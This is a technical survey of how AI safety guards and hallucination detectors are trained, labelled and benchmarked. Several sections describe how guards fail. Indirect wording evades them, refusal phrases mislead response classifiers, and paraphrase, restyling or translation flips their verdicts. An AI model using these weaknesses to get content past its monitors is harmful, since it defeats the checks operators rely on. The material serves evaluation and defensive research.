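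Qwen's policy has a category for jailbreaks but none for injections, and Faulkner and colleagues don't report which policy they gave gpt-oss-safeguard, so it is unclear how many of the misses were errors under the policy each guard was applying. Only 12 datasets contain unsafe items, so a guard that caught every harmful request and jailbreak but nothing in the other nine datasets would have an average miss rate of 75%. All three guards missed less than that, so they must have caught some of the attacks in those nine.

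Fomin's results for Llama Guard show how much a guard's performance depends on the kinds of input it covers. It caught 97.4% of harmful requests, but only 28.9% of jailbreaks and 27.4% of injections hidden in outside data. A service that needs to stop injections should not rely on this guard, but its low score on injections does not show that it misjudges harmful content.

### Predicting when the guard is wrong

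The second model is meant for services that have promised customers that nobody will read their prompts, and so can't label real traffic. It receives an input x and the guard's verdict ŷ, and estimates the probability that ŷ matches the true label y:

c = P(y = ŷ | x, ŷ).

Faulkner and colleagues trained it on labelled public data and tested it on held-out datasets. The table's second column gives the accuracy of always trusting the guard, so anything above that is a gain. GPT-5.4, prompted with ten labelled examples, did best for all three guards. A fine-tuned model with 14 billion parameters reached 73 to 76%, and a small network that takes embeddings as input reached 70 to 73%. The gains were uneven across datasets, and for Qwen3Guard, the GPT-5.4 versions improved on the guard for only six to eight of the 13.

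With only two classes, knowing whether a guard's verdict is right also reveals the correct label. Reversing every verdict that GPT-5.4 marks as wrong would therefore produce a classifier with GPT-5.4's accuracy. GPT-5.4's instructions also described the task as detecting jailbreaks and prompt injection, and the guards may never have received that definition. Much of the gain may come from a stronger model applying the right policy.

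The estimates are more useful for deciding when to abstain and send a case to another check. To measure this, Faulkner and colleagues sorted the verdicts from most to least trusted. If R(k) is the share of errors among the first k of N verdicts, the area under the risk–coverage curve is

AURC = (1/N) Σ R(k).

For four verdicts, one of them wrong, the AURC is 0.06 if the wrong one comes last and 0.52 if it comes first. The guards' AURCs ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, and the best second models lowered them to between 0.17 and 0.22. If at most 10% of the accepted verdicts could be wrong, the system could accept 24 to 36% of all verdicts. If the limit was 15%, it could accept 38 to 52%.

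These cut-offs came from labelled test data, which the intended services don't have. The probabilities can't replace the labels, because their average calibration error was at least 20 points. An operator would have to set the cut-off on other data and accept that the real error rate might differ. Stricter privacy greatly reduced the share of verdicts the second model could accept. When the model received only a noisy binary fingerprint of each prompt, it could accept 14% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts at the 10% limit, and under 2% of the other two guards'.

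### A fall from 0.834 to 0.448

PAN is a series of competitions in text analysis. In one of its 2026 tasks, entrants received a request and an AI model's written reasoning, and had to judge whether the reasoning was safe. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes an entry that tried several methods. The scores are macro-averaged F1.

| Method | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder | 0.834 | 0.448 |
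| Word-frequency classifier | 0.793 | 0.500 |
| Refusal patterns alone | 0.624 | 0.350 |
| Decision trees on 28 text features | 0.502 | 0.362 |
| Separate checks of request and refusal | – | 0.640 |
| Several signals combined | – | 0.660 |

Random guessing on a balanced test would score about 0.5. The training texts were in one language and ran to 8,000 to 12,000 characters. The test texts averaged 424 characters and covered more than 15 languages. Because length and language changed together, the result can't show which change hurt performance more.

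Condrey concludes that the method with the best validation score did worst on the test, but two others in the table had lower test scores. Validation scores were higher than test scores for every method validated, but they still roughly separated the better methods from the worse.

To address this, the team replaced one hard question with two easier ones. Claude Sonnet judged whether the request was harmful, and the system searched for a refusal using more than 100 text patterns in 22 languages. It labeled the reasoning unsafe if the request was harmful and it found no refusal. This scored 0.640. Adding further signals raised the score to 0.660, which placed third among seven teams, behind a winning score of 0.75.

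### What comparisons between guards measure

Anyone choosing a guard from a published ranking faces the same two problems, unfamiliar data and mismatched policies. Harsh and colleagues compared guards on 79,331 prompts in a workshop paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR. Recall ranged from 84% for Qwen Guard to 16% for a hate-speech classifier, with Llama Guard 4 at 33% and gpt-oss-safeguard at 25%.

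Nearly three quarters of the unsafe items are pieces of web text, labeled unsafe because an automated toxicity score exceeded 0.5. Few are requests for help. Llama Guard 4 caught 12% of the profanity, while NVIDIA's Nemotron guard, whose policy has a profanity category, caught 85%. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) lists the hazard categories that Llama Guard 4 follows, and profanity isn't among them. But Llama Guard 4 also caught only 33% of the hate speech, which is on the list, so missing categories don't explain every miss.

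The ranking also changes with the source of the test data. Qwen Guard, first overall, caught every harmful item from HarmBench but only 55% of those from StrongREJECT, where the next four guards caught all of them. ShieldGemma had the highest precision of the 14 guards but missed 55% of the unsafe prompts, so it looks too permissive. In *TRACE* (2026), which compared 18 guards, ShieldGemma models look too strict because their false-positive rates were much higher than their miss rates. PolyGuard-8B was more balanced in *TRACE*, missing 9.6% of unsafe prompts and flagging 9.1% of safe ones.

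Artificial Analysis partnered with NVIDIA on *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that includes several NVIDIA guards. Artificial Analysis describes its analysis as independent and publishes the prompts and policies it used. Each guard classified 1,699 prompts from WildGuardTest, 5,083 from ToxicChat and 450 from XSTest. The main score is the unweighted average of the three F1 scores, so one XSTest prompt carries about 11 times the weight of a ToxicChat prompt.

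Artificial Analysis gave a broad policy to guards that accept one, while guards with a built-in policy kept their own. The ranking therefore partly reflects how well the broad policy matches the datasets' labels. WildGuard also has an advantage on WildGuardTest, which is the test split of the dataset it trained on, so the test examples resemble its training data as they would in a random split.

### Alarming words and blunt wording

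XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that use words common in harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, so a guard can't score well by passing everything. According to *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), the reasoning guard ARBITER wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts after training on a different dataset. That is 12 prompts, and the 95% interval for the rate is roughly 2.5% to 8%.

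Islam and colleagues found a lower rate for LR-Guard, so a classifier doesn't need to write out its reasoning to achieve one. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tested another remedy, training a small classifier on explanations as well as labels. In most cases, this classifier flagged fewer harmless XSTest prompts than a version trained on labels alone.

Guards that react to alarming words also tend to miss harmful requests that avoid those words. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote 647 harmful requests in indirect, direct and blunt versions with the same intent, and set thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary WildChat prompts.

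| | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Flagged by Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| Flagged by gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |
| Answered by the assistant, Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 11% | 2% |

The guards perform worst on the wording that the assistant is most willing to answer. When two guards were combined so that either could flag a request, no pair beat the best single guard with total false positives held at 1%.

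Karne then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on all three versions of each harmful request. Recall on requests that the assistant answers rose from 24% to 98%, but the guard also flagged more harmless text. Adding harmless requests written at the same three levels reduced the false alarms and left recall at 89%. Adding hard negatives from OR-Bench, the usual way to reduce false alarms, cancelled the gains on other benchmarks because it trained the guard to discount indirect wording. Paired examples help only if they differ in harm and match in everything else, including bluntness.

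### Refusal phrases, length and writing style

Training data for response classifiers also contain shortcuts. Harmful responses often come from models without safety training, as they did for Qwen, so the style of the generating model predicts the label. Length also predicts the label, because a refusal is usually much shorter than a full answer.

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang et al., 2026) reports that all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in the WildGuardMix training data are labelled "harmless". Guards trained on such data tend to classify responses containing refusal language as safe, even when the rest of the response is harmful. Switching off a small set of internal components in seven guards cut the average rate of these failures from 16.4% to 3.4%, while F1 on unmodified responses fell by 0.3 points. Better training data may prevent the problem. Two guards trained on Aegis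 2.0, which adds 5,200 more varied safe responses, failed only about 5% of the time, close to their rate with unrelated sentences.

Specific wording typical of the generating model can also mislead a classifier. In another PAN task, the goal was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a solution. Condrey used a feature that detected a heading typical of DeepSeek-R1. The heading appeared in 93.6% of the training material the feature was meant to identify and nowhere in the test set. Adding vocabulary measures that apply to any text raised the validation score by 0.172 but the test score by only 0.009. A vote between two Claude models, with the old classifier breaking ties, raised the test score from 0.69 to 0.85.

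Style also affects the language models that judge other models' safety. *Style Over Substance* (2026) reports that restyling replies without changing their content flipped 8 to 20% of some judges' verdicts, and recommends publishing this flip rate beside any safety score.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tried to remove this sensitivity through training. They paraphrased each response, combined the guard's scores for all the versions into one target score, and trained the guard to give every version that score. Using the mean as the target made the guards more consistent but less accurate, because it pushed scores towards "safe". A target that usually leans towards the less safe scores worked better.

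Across six guards, at least one paraphrase changed the verdict on an average of 36% of responses before training and 15% afterwards. Accuracy on a standard benchmark rose by 1.6 points. The 36% figure overstates the problem in everyday use because it gives equal weight to confidently safe, borderline and confidently unsafe responses. The rate for confidently safe responses was below 1%.

The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar styles such as legal language and pirate talk. After training, Granite Guardian flipped its label on 27% of confidently safe responses in these styles, up from 19% before, and the larger Llama Guard did so on 10%, up from 6%.

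### Languages, dialects and long inputs

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found that guards that check AI agents change their verdicts more when instructions are translated than when they are reworded in English. Rewording changed the verdicts of general-purpose guards by at most 1.4 percentage points more than a control. It changed the verdicts of two guards built for agents, ShieldAgent and AgentDoG, by 3.5 and 1.8 points, and translation changed them two to three times as much. The guards' ranking hardly changed, so an English test may still identify the best guard for other languages but give inaccurate error rates for them.

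Even in English, phrasing can affect false positives. Polite, wordy instructions lowered one small model's false-positive rate by 4.8 points and raised another's by 3.0. A threshold tuned on terse test prompts might therefore flag too many or too few messages from polite customers.

There is less evidence on dialects. Abdelnasser and colleagues wrote 8,270 harmful prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and each of five regional varieties, for a total of 49,620. They tested Arabic assistants on these prompts, used guards to grade the answers, and found that results in the standard language didn't predict how an assistant's safety would change in dialect. The same paired prompts could measure a guard's recall in each variety, but not its false-positive rate, because every prompt is harmful.

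Classifiers can perform worse on long inputs even when the language and subject stay the same. One version of Ronchetti's method compares prompts with labelled examples using the activations at each prompt's last token instead of embeddings. When all the labelled examples were short, its AUROC on harmful content, averaged over two language models, fell from 0.742 on prompts of up to 256 tokens to 0.554 on prompts of more than 1,000. Activations change systematically with length, so those of a long prompt don't closely match those of any short example.

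Comparing long prompts with longer labelled examples raised the AUROC to 0.722. Also scoring the activations at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised it to 0.828, above the original result on short prompts. But these prompts were harmful throughout, and embeddings of the first 256 tokens alone did nearly as well. Detecting a short harmful request in a long harmless document, as Google's averaging probe failed to do, is harder.

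## What counts as a hallucination, and who labels it

Hallucination labels depend on evidence instead of a policy, so a developer first has to decide which evidence counts and how much text each label covers.

### Faithful answers and true answers

An answer is faithful if the supplied source supports everything in it, and factual if it is true. If a pharmacy leaflet misprints the daily limit for paracetamol as 18 tablets instead of eight, an answer that repeats the limit of 18 is faithful to the leaflet but not factual.

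| Answer | Faithful to the leaflet | Factual |
|---|---|---|
| "No more than 18 tablets in 24 hours." | Yes | No |
| "No more than eight tablets in 24 hours." | No | Yes |

A detector that checks faithfulness would pass the dangerous answer and flag the safe one. Facts can also change over time, while faithfulness to a fixed document doesn't, so *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how hallucination benchmarks differ, defines factuality relative to a date.

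Most datasets for assistants that answer from retrieved documents label faithfulness. One of the most widely used is *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). Niu, Wu and colleagues argue that such assistants are normally told not to state unsupported facts, and that a model's own knowledge may be out of date. Their annotators therefore marked unsupported details as hallucinations even if they might be true, but gave the possibly true ones an extra tag. The tag covers 13.5% of all marked spans and 29% of those in question answering. A developer who cares only about factuality might want to remove many of these hallucination labels.

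One labeling rule accounts for 209 of GPT-4's 354 marked spans in RAGTruth's restaurant task, where models describe restaurants from structured data with some empty fields. Niu and colleagues treat an empty field as "unknown". If the field for outdoor seating is empty and the model writes that the restaurant has no outdoor seating, they count this as a hallucination.

### Answers, sentences, claims and spans

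A label can cover a whole answer, a sentence, a single claim or a span (a marked stretch of characters or tokens). In one RAGTruth example, the source recipe lists onions, but the model writes, "Stir in cooked onions, cheese, salt, pepper, and bacon." The table shows what an annotator would label as hallucinated if they considered "cooked" unsupported.

| Unit | Text labelled as hallucinated |
|---|---|
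| Answer | The whole recipe |
| Sentence | All nine words |
| Claim | "The onions are cooked", but none of the claims about other ingredients |
| Span | "cooked" |

Another annotator might reasonably think the recipe implies cooked onions, which would change all four labels. The disagreement would affect one word at the span level but the entire recipe at the answer level.

Most datasets treat an answer as hallucinated if any part of it is, so a single sentence can change the label. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a three-sentence answer about the Battle of Gettysburg. The answer has the right date and place but adds a casualty figure that isn't in the source, so the whole answer counts as unfaithful. The rule also magnifies annotators' mistakes. If they wrongly flagged 5% of supported sentences, independently,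 23% of five-sentence answers with no unsupported claims would be labelled as hallucinated.

Labeling each claim separately distinguishes supported from unsupported content within a sentence. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits one long sentence about a free trial into five claims, of which the source supports two, contradicts two and doesn't mention one. But the share of unsupported claims depends on how the text is divided. Suppose an answer makes five claims about ingredients, and the only unsupported detail is the word "cooked" in "stir in cooked onions". The unsupported share is 20% if that phrase is one claim, but 17% if "the onions are cooked" is a separate sixth claim.

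Developers can combine span labels into sentence or answer labels, but they can't reliably do the reverse. *CORTEX* (2026) used a dataset that had only sentence labels, so it created token labels by marking every token in each flagged sentence. In the onion example, this method would mislabel eight of the nine words.

Annotators who agree on an error also often mark different boundaries for its span. Belikova and Rykov studied 154 English answers that each had spans from several annotators. They treated one annotator's spans as a detector's predictions and scored them against the text that most of the others had marked. The average F1 was 0.65 when they counted overlapping characters, but only 0.29 when the boundaries had to match exactly. They propose an additional metric that counts as correct any prediction lying entirely inside a marked span. A detector could get a perfect score on this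 metric by marking a single character in each span, so they recommend reporting it alongside a measure of overlap.

### People marking spans in real answers

Niu and colleagues built RAGTruth by giving 2,965 inputs to six language models and collecting 17,790 answers. The tasks were answering everyday questions from retrieved passages, describing restaurants and other businesses from structured data, and summarising news. Two annotators, with degrees in English, communications or a related field, independently marked the hallucinated spans in each answer. They also recorded whether each span contradicted the source or added information that wasn't in it, and whether the error was evident or subtle. A third review followed when the two differed considerably.

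The annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans. They found at least one hallucination in 43% of all responses. The rate was 69% for business descriptions and 29% for answers to questions.

The main bias of this method is that people overlook errors. Yu and colleagues report that re-annotating 408 RAGTruth answers increased the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. Some of the increase may come from stricter rules or splitting errors into more spans. But if all 865 spans are real errors, a detector that found every one would have a precision of only 10% against the original labels.

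Yu and colleagues then checked 2,675 answers from RAGTruth's test data. A language model flagged 1,546 answers because it disagreed with their original labels, and two of the researchers reviewed each one. After this review, the number of hallucination cases rose by a factor of 1.68. Errors that both the original annotators and the language model missed remain unlabelled, but more than 98% of the labels were correct in a random check of 70 unflagged answers.

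### Injecting errors into correct text

A developer can avoid searching for errors by creating them. Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HalluPeer*, did this with peer reviews of scientific papers. They count a statement in a review as hallucinated if the paper contradicts or doesn't support it. They created examples in four steps:

1. They started with nine broad kinds of error, such as a wrong number or name, and used language models and human experts to develop them into a detailed taxonomy.
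2. They tagged each sentence of a real review by topic and chose errors that would fit. For example, wrong numbers mostly went into sentences about a paper's evaluation.
3. A language model rewrote the sentence to contain the chosen error.
4. A language model compared the new sentence with the original, and the pipeline discarded it if the meaning hadn't changed.

The last step shows that the meaning changed, but the new sentence might still be true of the paper. The original reviews are labelled "correct" but can also contain errors. Lin and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only reviews that closely matched the meta-review, which summarises the reviewers' assessments.

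A more serious bias is that injected errors can be much easier to detect than natural ones. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model separately on several datasets. It reached an AUROC of 0.999 on HaluEval, where a language model wrote wrong answers on request. On natural errors, it reached 0.871 on RAGTruth's questions and 0.777 on the researchers' own dataset.

### How HalluPeer did on 20 authentic errors

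Lin and colleagues also tested whether a detector trained only on injected errors could find real ones. Two experts read 1,161 reviews from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and found hallucinations in 20. The detector had been trained on altered reviews from a different conference.

| Detector | Errors found, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 1,141 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on injected errors | 20 | 252 (22.1%) | 7% |
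| Qwen3-32B, prompted only | 19 | 337 (29.5%) | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted only | 20 | 376 (33.0%) | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted only | 17 | 3 (0.3%) | 85% |

Finding all 20 errors is weak evidence of perfect recall. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 83% to 100%, so the detector could miss as many as one error in six. The same model found 19 before training, so the improvement in recall comes from one review. The evidence that training reduced false alarms is stronger, because that comparison covers 1,141 reviews.

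The 20 cases also include only errors that the experts noticed. If they missed some, as RAGTruth's annotators seem to have done, the true recall could be lower, and some of the 252 flags counted as false alarms could be correct. Most are probably false, though, since only 11 were genuine when Lin and colleagues inspected 200 of the detector's flags from a larger set of reviews. Some of the false alarms came from reviewers quoting exaggerated claims in the paper.

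The researchers suggest using the detector first to narrow 1,161 reviews to 272 for closer checking. Claude Opus 4.7 would leave only 20 to check but would miss three of the known errors.

### Comparing with a reference answer

Many question-answering datasets contain a correct answer to each question, so a developer can label a model's answer automatically by measuring how closely it matches the dataset's. One common measure, ROUGE, counts the words or sequences of words that the two answers share.

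Suppose the reference answer is "eight tablets a day". The answer "eighteen tablets a day" has three of the same four words, so its ROUGE score is 0.75, above the usual threshold of 0.3 for counting an answer as correct. The answer "4 grams" is correct if the tablets are 500 milligrams each, but it scores zero. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE with human judgments on 200 answers, chosen to include many that ROUGE and a language model labeled differently. Most of the answers ROUGE flagged were hallucinations according to the human judgments, but it missed many others that people found.

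A stricter method is to check whether the reference implies everything in the answer. This would catch "eighteen", but it would also flag "eight tablets a day, at least four hours apart", because the reference doesn't mention the interval. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) tested such methods on 900 answers with human labels for factual correctness, and most of the methods' errors were false positives. A detector trained on labels from such methods could learn to treat helpful extra detail as a sign of hallucination.

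### Verdicts from another language model

A language model can compare an answer with the source and label it for much less than a person would charge. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) used GPT-4o to mark the hallucinated spans in a dataset called PsiloQA for about $535, enough to pay one RAGTruth annotator for 21 hours.

ZaandaTeika's *raghal-modernbert-large-en-v1* describes a detector trained on RAGTruth's answers with new labels. The open model GPT-OSS-120B marked unsupported spans, and for most tasks a second pass with a stricter prompt removed doubtful ones. The second pass could not add spans, so it could correct false alarms but not omissions.

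That design suits these judges, which typically flag too much. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared GPT-5 mini's labels with human labels on 1,853 answers. They agreed on 95.3%, but the model marked 83 of the 980 correct answers as wrong and only 4 of the 873 wrong answers as correct. The answers it wrongly rejected were typically hedged or incomplete, so a detector trained on its labels might learn to flag cautious wording. *LEMON* (2026) also found that the errors in Qwen2.5-32B's labels were mainly excess flags.

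The choice of judge also affects the labels. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), which tested judges on summaries, Qwen3-32B disagreed with a human annotator on 10 to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%.

### TRIVIA+ and the effect of wrong labels

Chen and colleagues, who work at Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University, set out seven properties that a hallucination benchmark should have:

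- natural errors instead of injected ones
- test labels that people have verified
- long source documents
- training labels with realistic mistakes
- both contradictions and unsupported additions
- answers from several language models
- several subject areas

None of the 23 existing benchmarks they examined had all seven, so they built TRIVIA+. It contains 3,224 answers from three models, and 35% of the answers are unfaithful. The source documents are up to 94,000 characters long. Annotators labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. Most answers had three annotators, and the rest had between two and six, depending on how much the annotators disagreed.

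Even these "clean" labels contain mistakes. After training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time. A majority vote of three would be right about 87% of the time if their errors were independent. The real figure may be higher, because Chen and colleagues removed the weakest annotators partway through.

They also made four sets of deliberately flawed labels. The first uses a language model's verdicts. The second, "dissenting worker", imitates poor training by using randomly chosen annotators' labels wherever they disagreed with the final ones. The third, "dissenting label", imitates poor quality control by replacing randomly chosen final labels with dissenting labels from annotators. The fourth flips labels at random.

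The table shows how one detector appears to perform when each set serves as the answer key. The detector is a language model with a prompt and three labelled examples, and its predictions are the same in every row.

| Test labels | Measured F1 | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.692 | 73.8% |
| Language model's verdicts | 0.929 | 93.0% |
| Dissenting worker | 0.682 | 71.6% |
| Dissenting label | 0.636 | 68.4% |
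| Random flips | 0.613 | 65.6% |

Whether wrong labels help or hurt the score depends on whether the detector makes the same mistakes. Let a be the detector's true accuracy and e the share of labels that are wrong. If the wrong labels are unrelated to the detector's errors, its measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

With a = 73.8% and e = 15%, this gives 66.7%, close to the measured 65.6%. If every wrong label instead matches one of the detector's own errors, the measured accuracy rises to a + e. The language model's verdicts come close to this case because the model uses the same basic prompt as the detector and so tends to make the same mistakes.

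Chen and colleagues give the noise level as 15% for all four sets, but this can't be right for the language model's verdicts. If 15% of the labels were wrong, the measured accuracy could be at most 88.8%, and it was 93.0%. They also report that the verdicts are 74.9% accurate, so about 25% are wrong.

Noise in the training labels had a smaller effect, lowering the fine-tuned detector's F1 from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643. Random flips gave the lowest score, although the paper's list of findings describes realistic noise as more harmful. The test set has only 645 answers, so differences this small could be due to chance.

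### How the origin of the errors changes what a score means

Belikova and Rykov treat a detector's score as specific to the benchmark it was measured on. One of the main differences between benchmarks is provenance, meaning how their errors arose.

| Provenance | How the errors arise | Example | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | A model makes them while doing the intended task | RAGTruth | The detector finds errors that those models make in normal use |
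| Semi-natural | A developer creates conditions that make errors likely | PsiloQA, where models answer without the document they need | The detector finds errors typical of those conditions |
| Synthetic | A person or model writes them deliberately | HaluEval, HalluPeer | The detector recognises errors produced by that method |

Their own experiments cover span metrics and don't compare detectors across the three kinds. Chen and colleagues found a gap between HaluEval and natural errors, which supports the distinction, although those datasets also differ in their questions and document length. In a second comparison, from ZaandaTeika, an encoder trained on PsiloQA had an F1 of 57 on RAGTruth, compared with 78 for the same kind of encoder trained on RAGTruth's answers.

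A dataset of naturally occurring errors can still contain a higher proportion of hallucinations than ordinary use would produce. Chen and colleagues chose questions for which one model's answer had little word overlap with the reference, to find more hallucinations per hour of annotation. At a base rate of 5%, the precision of their detector with three labelled examples would fall from 58.5% to about 12%.

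## Training and testing hallucination detectors

A developer with labelled answers can build two kinds of detector. A text detector takes the source and the answer as input and flags statements that the source doesn't support. An activation probe uses the hidden states (activations) that a language model computes while writing or reading the answer to estimate whether the answer is wrong. Text detectors work with any assistant, but probes need access to a model's activations.

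### Entailment models and written verdicts

Many text detectors build on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. The model receives a source passage and a sentence and assigns a probability to each of three classes: the passage supports the sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. The training loss is cross-entropy.

To check an answer, the system splits it into sentences, compares each with the source, and flags any whose probability of support is below a threshold. In the pharmacy's answer, "No more than eight in 24 hours" might get a probability of 0.95 and "You can drink alcohol with them" only 0.03. Each comparison takes one pass through the model. If the system has to split a long source into five parts, a six-sentence answer takes 30 passes.

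In *Lynx*, Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to judge the whole answer at once. Lynx receives the question, the source and the answer, then writes its reasoning as bullet points, followed by "PASS" or "FAIL". GPT-4o wrote the reasoning for the 2,400 training examples, and the loss is the cross-entropy over the written text. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and took 32 high-end H100 processors to train. Writing the reasoning makes each check slow, and the verdict itself doesn't identify the faulty sentence.

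### Classifying tokens and quoting spans

A token classifier locates the error directly. LettuceDetect is a family of open detectors that began with this design. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, LettuceDetect-mmBERT-base, an encoder with 307 million parameters that reads up to 8,192 tokens of source, question and answer. It gives each answer token a probability of being unsupported, and it is trained to minimise the cross-entropy averaged over those tokens. The source tokens influence the scores but have no labels. At inference, the encoder runs once, and the software then joins neighbouring flagged tokens into spans.

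A low loss can be misleading because most tokens are supported. If five of an answer's 150 tokens are unsupported and the classifier gives every token a 3% probability of being unsupported, the loss is only 0.15, but the classifier detects none of the five. Kovács and colleagues therefore chose the encoder version with the best F1 on hallucinated tokens.

A generative span detector reads the same texts but writes out a list of the unsupported phrases. The software then searches the answer for each phrase to find its position. This can fail if the detector misquotes the answer, or if a phrase appears twice and is wrong only once. The loss is the cross-entropy over the tokens of the list, so developers can train an ordinary language model without adding a classification head. Niu and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B this way for one epoch on RAGTruth's training data, using four A100 processors.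 On RAGTruth's test answers, the trained model had an F1 of 78.7 for deciding whether an answer contained a hallucination, compared with 63.4 for GPT-4-turbo with written instructions. For locating the hallucinated text, the scores were 52.7 and 28.3.

### How much of the error did the detector find?

The gap between 78.7 and 52.7 arises because the two scores count different things. Suppose the unsupported text covers characters 20 to 40 of an answer and the detector flags characters 30 to 50. Each span is 20 characters long, and they share 10. With G for the set of truly unsupported characters and P for the flagged ones, the usual metrics are:

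| Metric | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Span precision | shared / P | 10 / 20 = 0.5 |
| Span recall | shared / G | 10 / 20 = 0.5 |
| Span F1 | 2 × shared / (P + G) | 20 / 40 = 0.5 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | shared / (characters in either) | 10 / 30 = 0.33 |
| Answer-level verdict | Did it flag a faulty answer? | Correct |

If the detector had flagged characters 100 to 120 instead, span F1 and IoU would be zero, but the answer-level verdict would still be correct. For a single answer, F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two metrics rank detectors the same way. Their rankings can differ when an evaluator combines scores from many answers.

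Niu and colleagues pool the characters from the whole test set, which gives long spans more influence. If a detector finds all of an invented 200-character paragraph but misses a 10-character wrong dose in another answer, its pooled recall is 95%. Its average recall over the two answers is 50%, which better reflects the harm. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) counts tokens instead of characters, so a long single-token word counts the same as a short one.

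Averaging over answers also requires a score for correct answers in which the detector flags nothing, since the labeled and flagged sets are both empty. If that score is 1 and half the answers are correct, a detector that never flags anything averages 0.5.

### Apple's detector, trained on span overlap

Cross-entropy rewards a detector for reproducing the exact tokens of the labelled list, which is only loosely related to span F1. In *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained directly on span F1. Their detector, RL4HS, developed at Apple, writes out its reasoning before listing the spans.

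Without this training, reasoning barely improved Qwen2.5-7B's average span F1, which was 16.0 when the model listed spans directly and 16.2 when it reasoned first. Reasoning helped considerably more when the researchers sampled many outputs for each answer and kept the best one. The model could sometimes produce a good list, and the training was meant to make it do so more often.

For each training example, the model writes 16 outputs. Each earns a reward R equal to its span F1, or 1 if the answer has no errors and the output lists none. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), converts the reward to an advantage:

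A = (R − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training then makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and limits how much each update can change the model.

This turned out to favour empty lists. The invented groups below have four outputs each.

| Training answer | Output | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
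| Contains an error | One empty list | 0 | −0.58 |
| Contains an error | Two lists with the wrong text | 0 | −0.58 each |
| Contains an error | One list with part of the error | 0.6 | +1.73 |
| Correct | Two empty lists | 1 | +1 each |
| Correct | Two lists with some text | 0 | −1 each |

The average advantage is +0.47 for an empty list and −0.28 for a non-empty one. The detector receives the full reward for an empty list whenever the answer is correct, but it receives a reward for finding an error only if it also identifies the error's approximate location. During training, the detector's precision stayed high but its recall gradually fell.

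Su and colleagues multiplied the advantages for correct answers by 0.5, which changes the averages in the example to +0.14 and −0.08. Reducing the reward for correct answers would not help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. The table gives span F1 on RAGTruth.

| Detector | Summaries | Questions | Business descriptions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 36.5 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 42.2 |
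| o3, prompted | 48.5 | 49.9 | 55.2 | 51.2 |
| 7B, cross-entropy | 44.1 | 51.3 | 54.8 | 50.1 |
| 7B, GRPO | 51.2 | 55.0 | 56.3 | 54.2 |
| 7B, GRPO with halved advantages | 50.9 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 55.9 |
| 14B, cross-entropy | 52.7 | 53.9 | 59.6 | 55.4 |
| 14B, GRPO with halved advantages | 57.6 | 54.8 | 62.6 | 58.3 |

Training on the metric helped at both sizes. The evidence for halving the advantages is narrower, since most of the gain comes from business descriptions. The score on summaries fell slightly, and the 1.4-point rise on questions is well within that result's standard deviation of 4.4.

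GPT-5 scored low because its precision was 30%. Its recall was 71%, higher than that of any trained detector in the table. Some of its false alarms may be real errors that RAGTruth's annotators overlooked. A detector trained on the same annotators' labels learns which errors they tended to mark, which helps it on the test.

Su and colleagues describe the learned reasoning as genuine and faithful, based on individual cases. In one case, the detector correctly flags a claim that a restaurant offers catering, but its reasoning mostly repeats that the claim "seems inconsistent" and suggests a typing error. The detector also often makes mistakes when converting between 24-hour and 12-hour times. The reasoning may therefore improve the verdict without explaining it well. It also requires more computation, because the detector has to write several steps before it can list any spans. Training ran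 on eight H100 processors.

### LettuceDetect on code, tool output and documents

RAGTruth contains ordinary prose and some business data but no program code. Coding assistants answer from repositories and test logs, and one invented function name in an answer can break a program. In July 2026, Kovács and colleagues published 74,285 new examples from code, tool output, research papers, software documentation and Wikipedia.

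The researchers started with correct answers, which for code were real fixes to problems reported on GitHub. A language model proposed a small replacement, such as a plausible function that doesn't exist, and a program inserted it and recorded its position. The program rejected edits that changed too much of the answer or introduced a name already present in the evidence. About half of the attempted code edits passed. The test code came from 12 repositories that the detectors had not seen in training, and the researchers reviewed every code example in the test with help from a language model.

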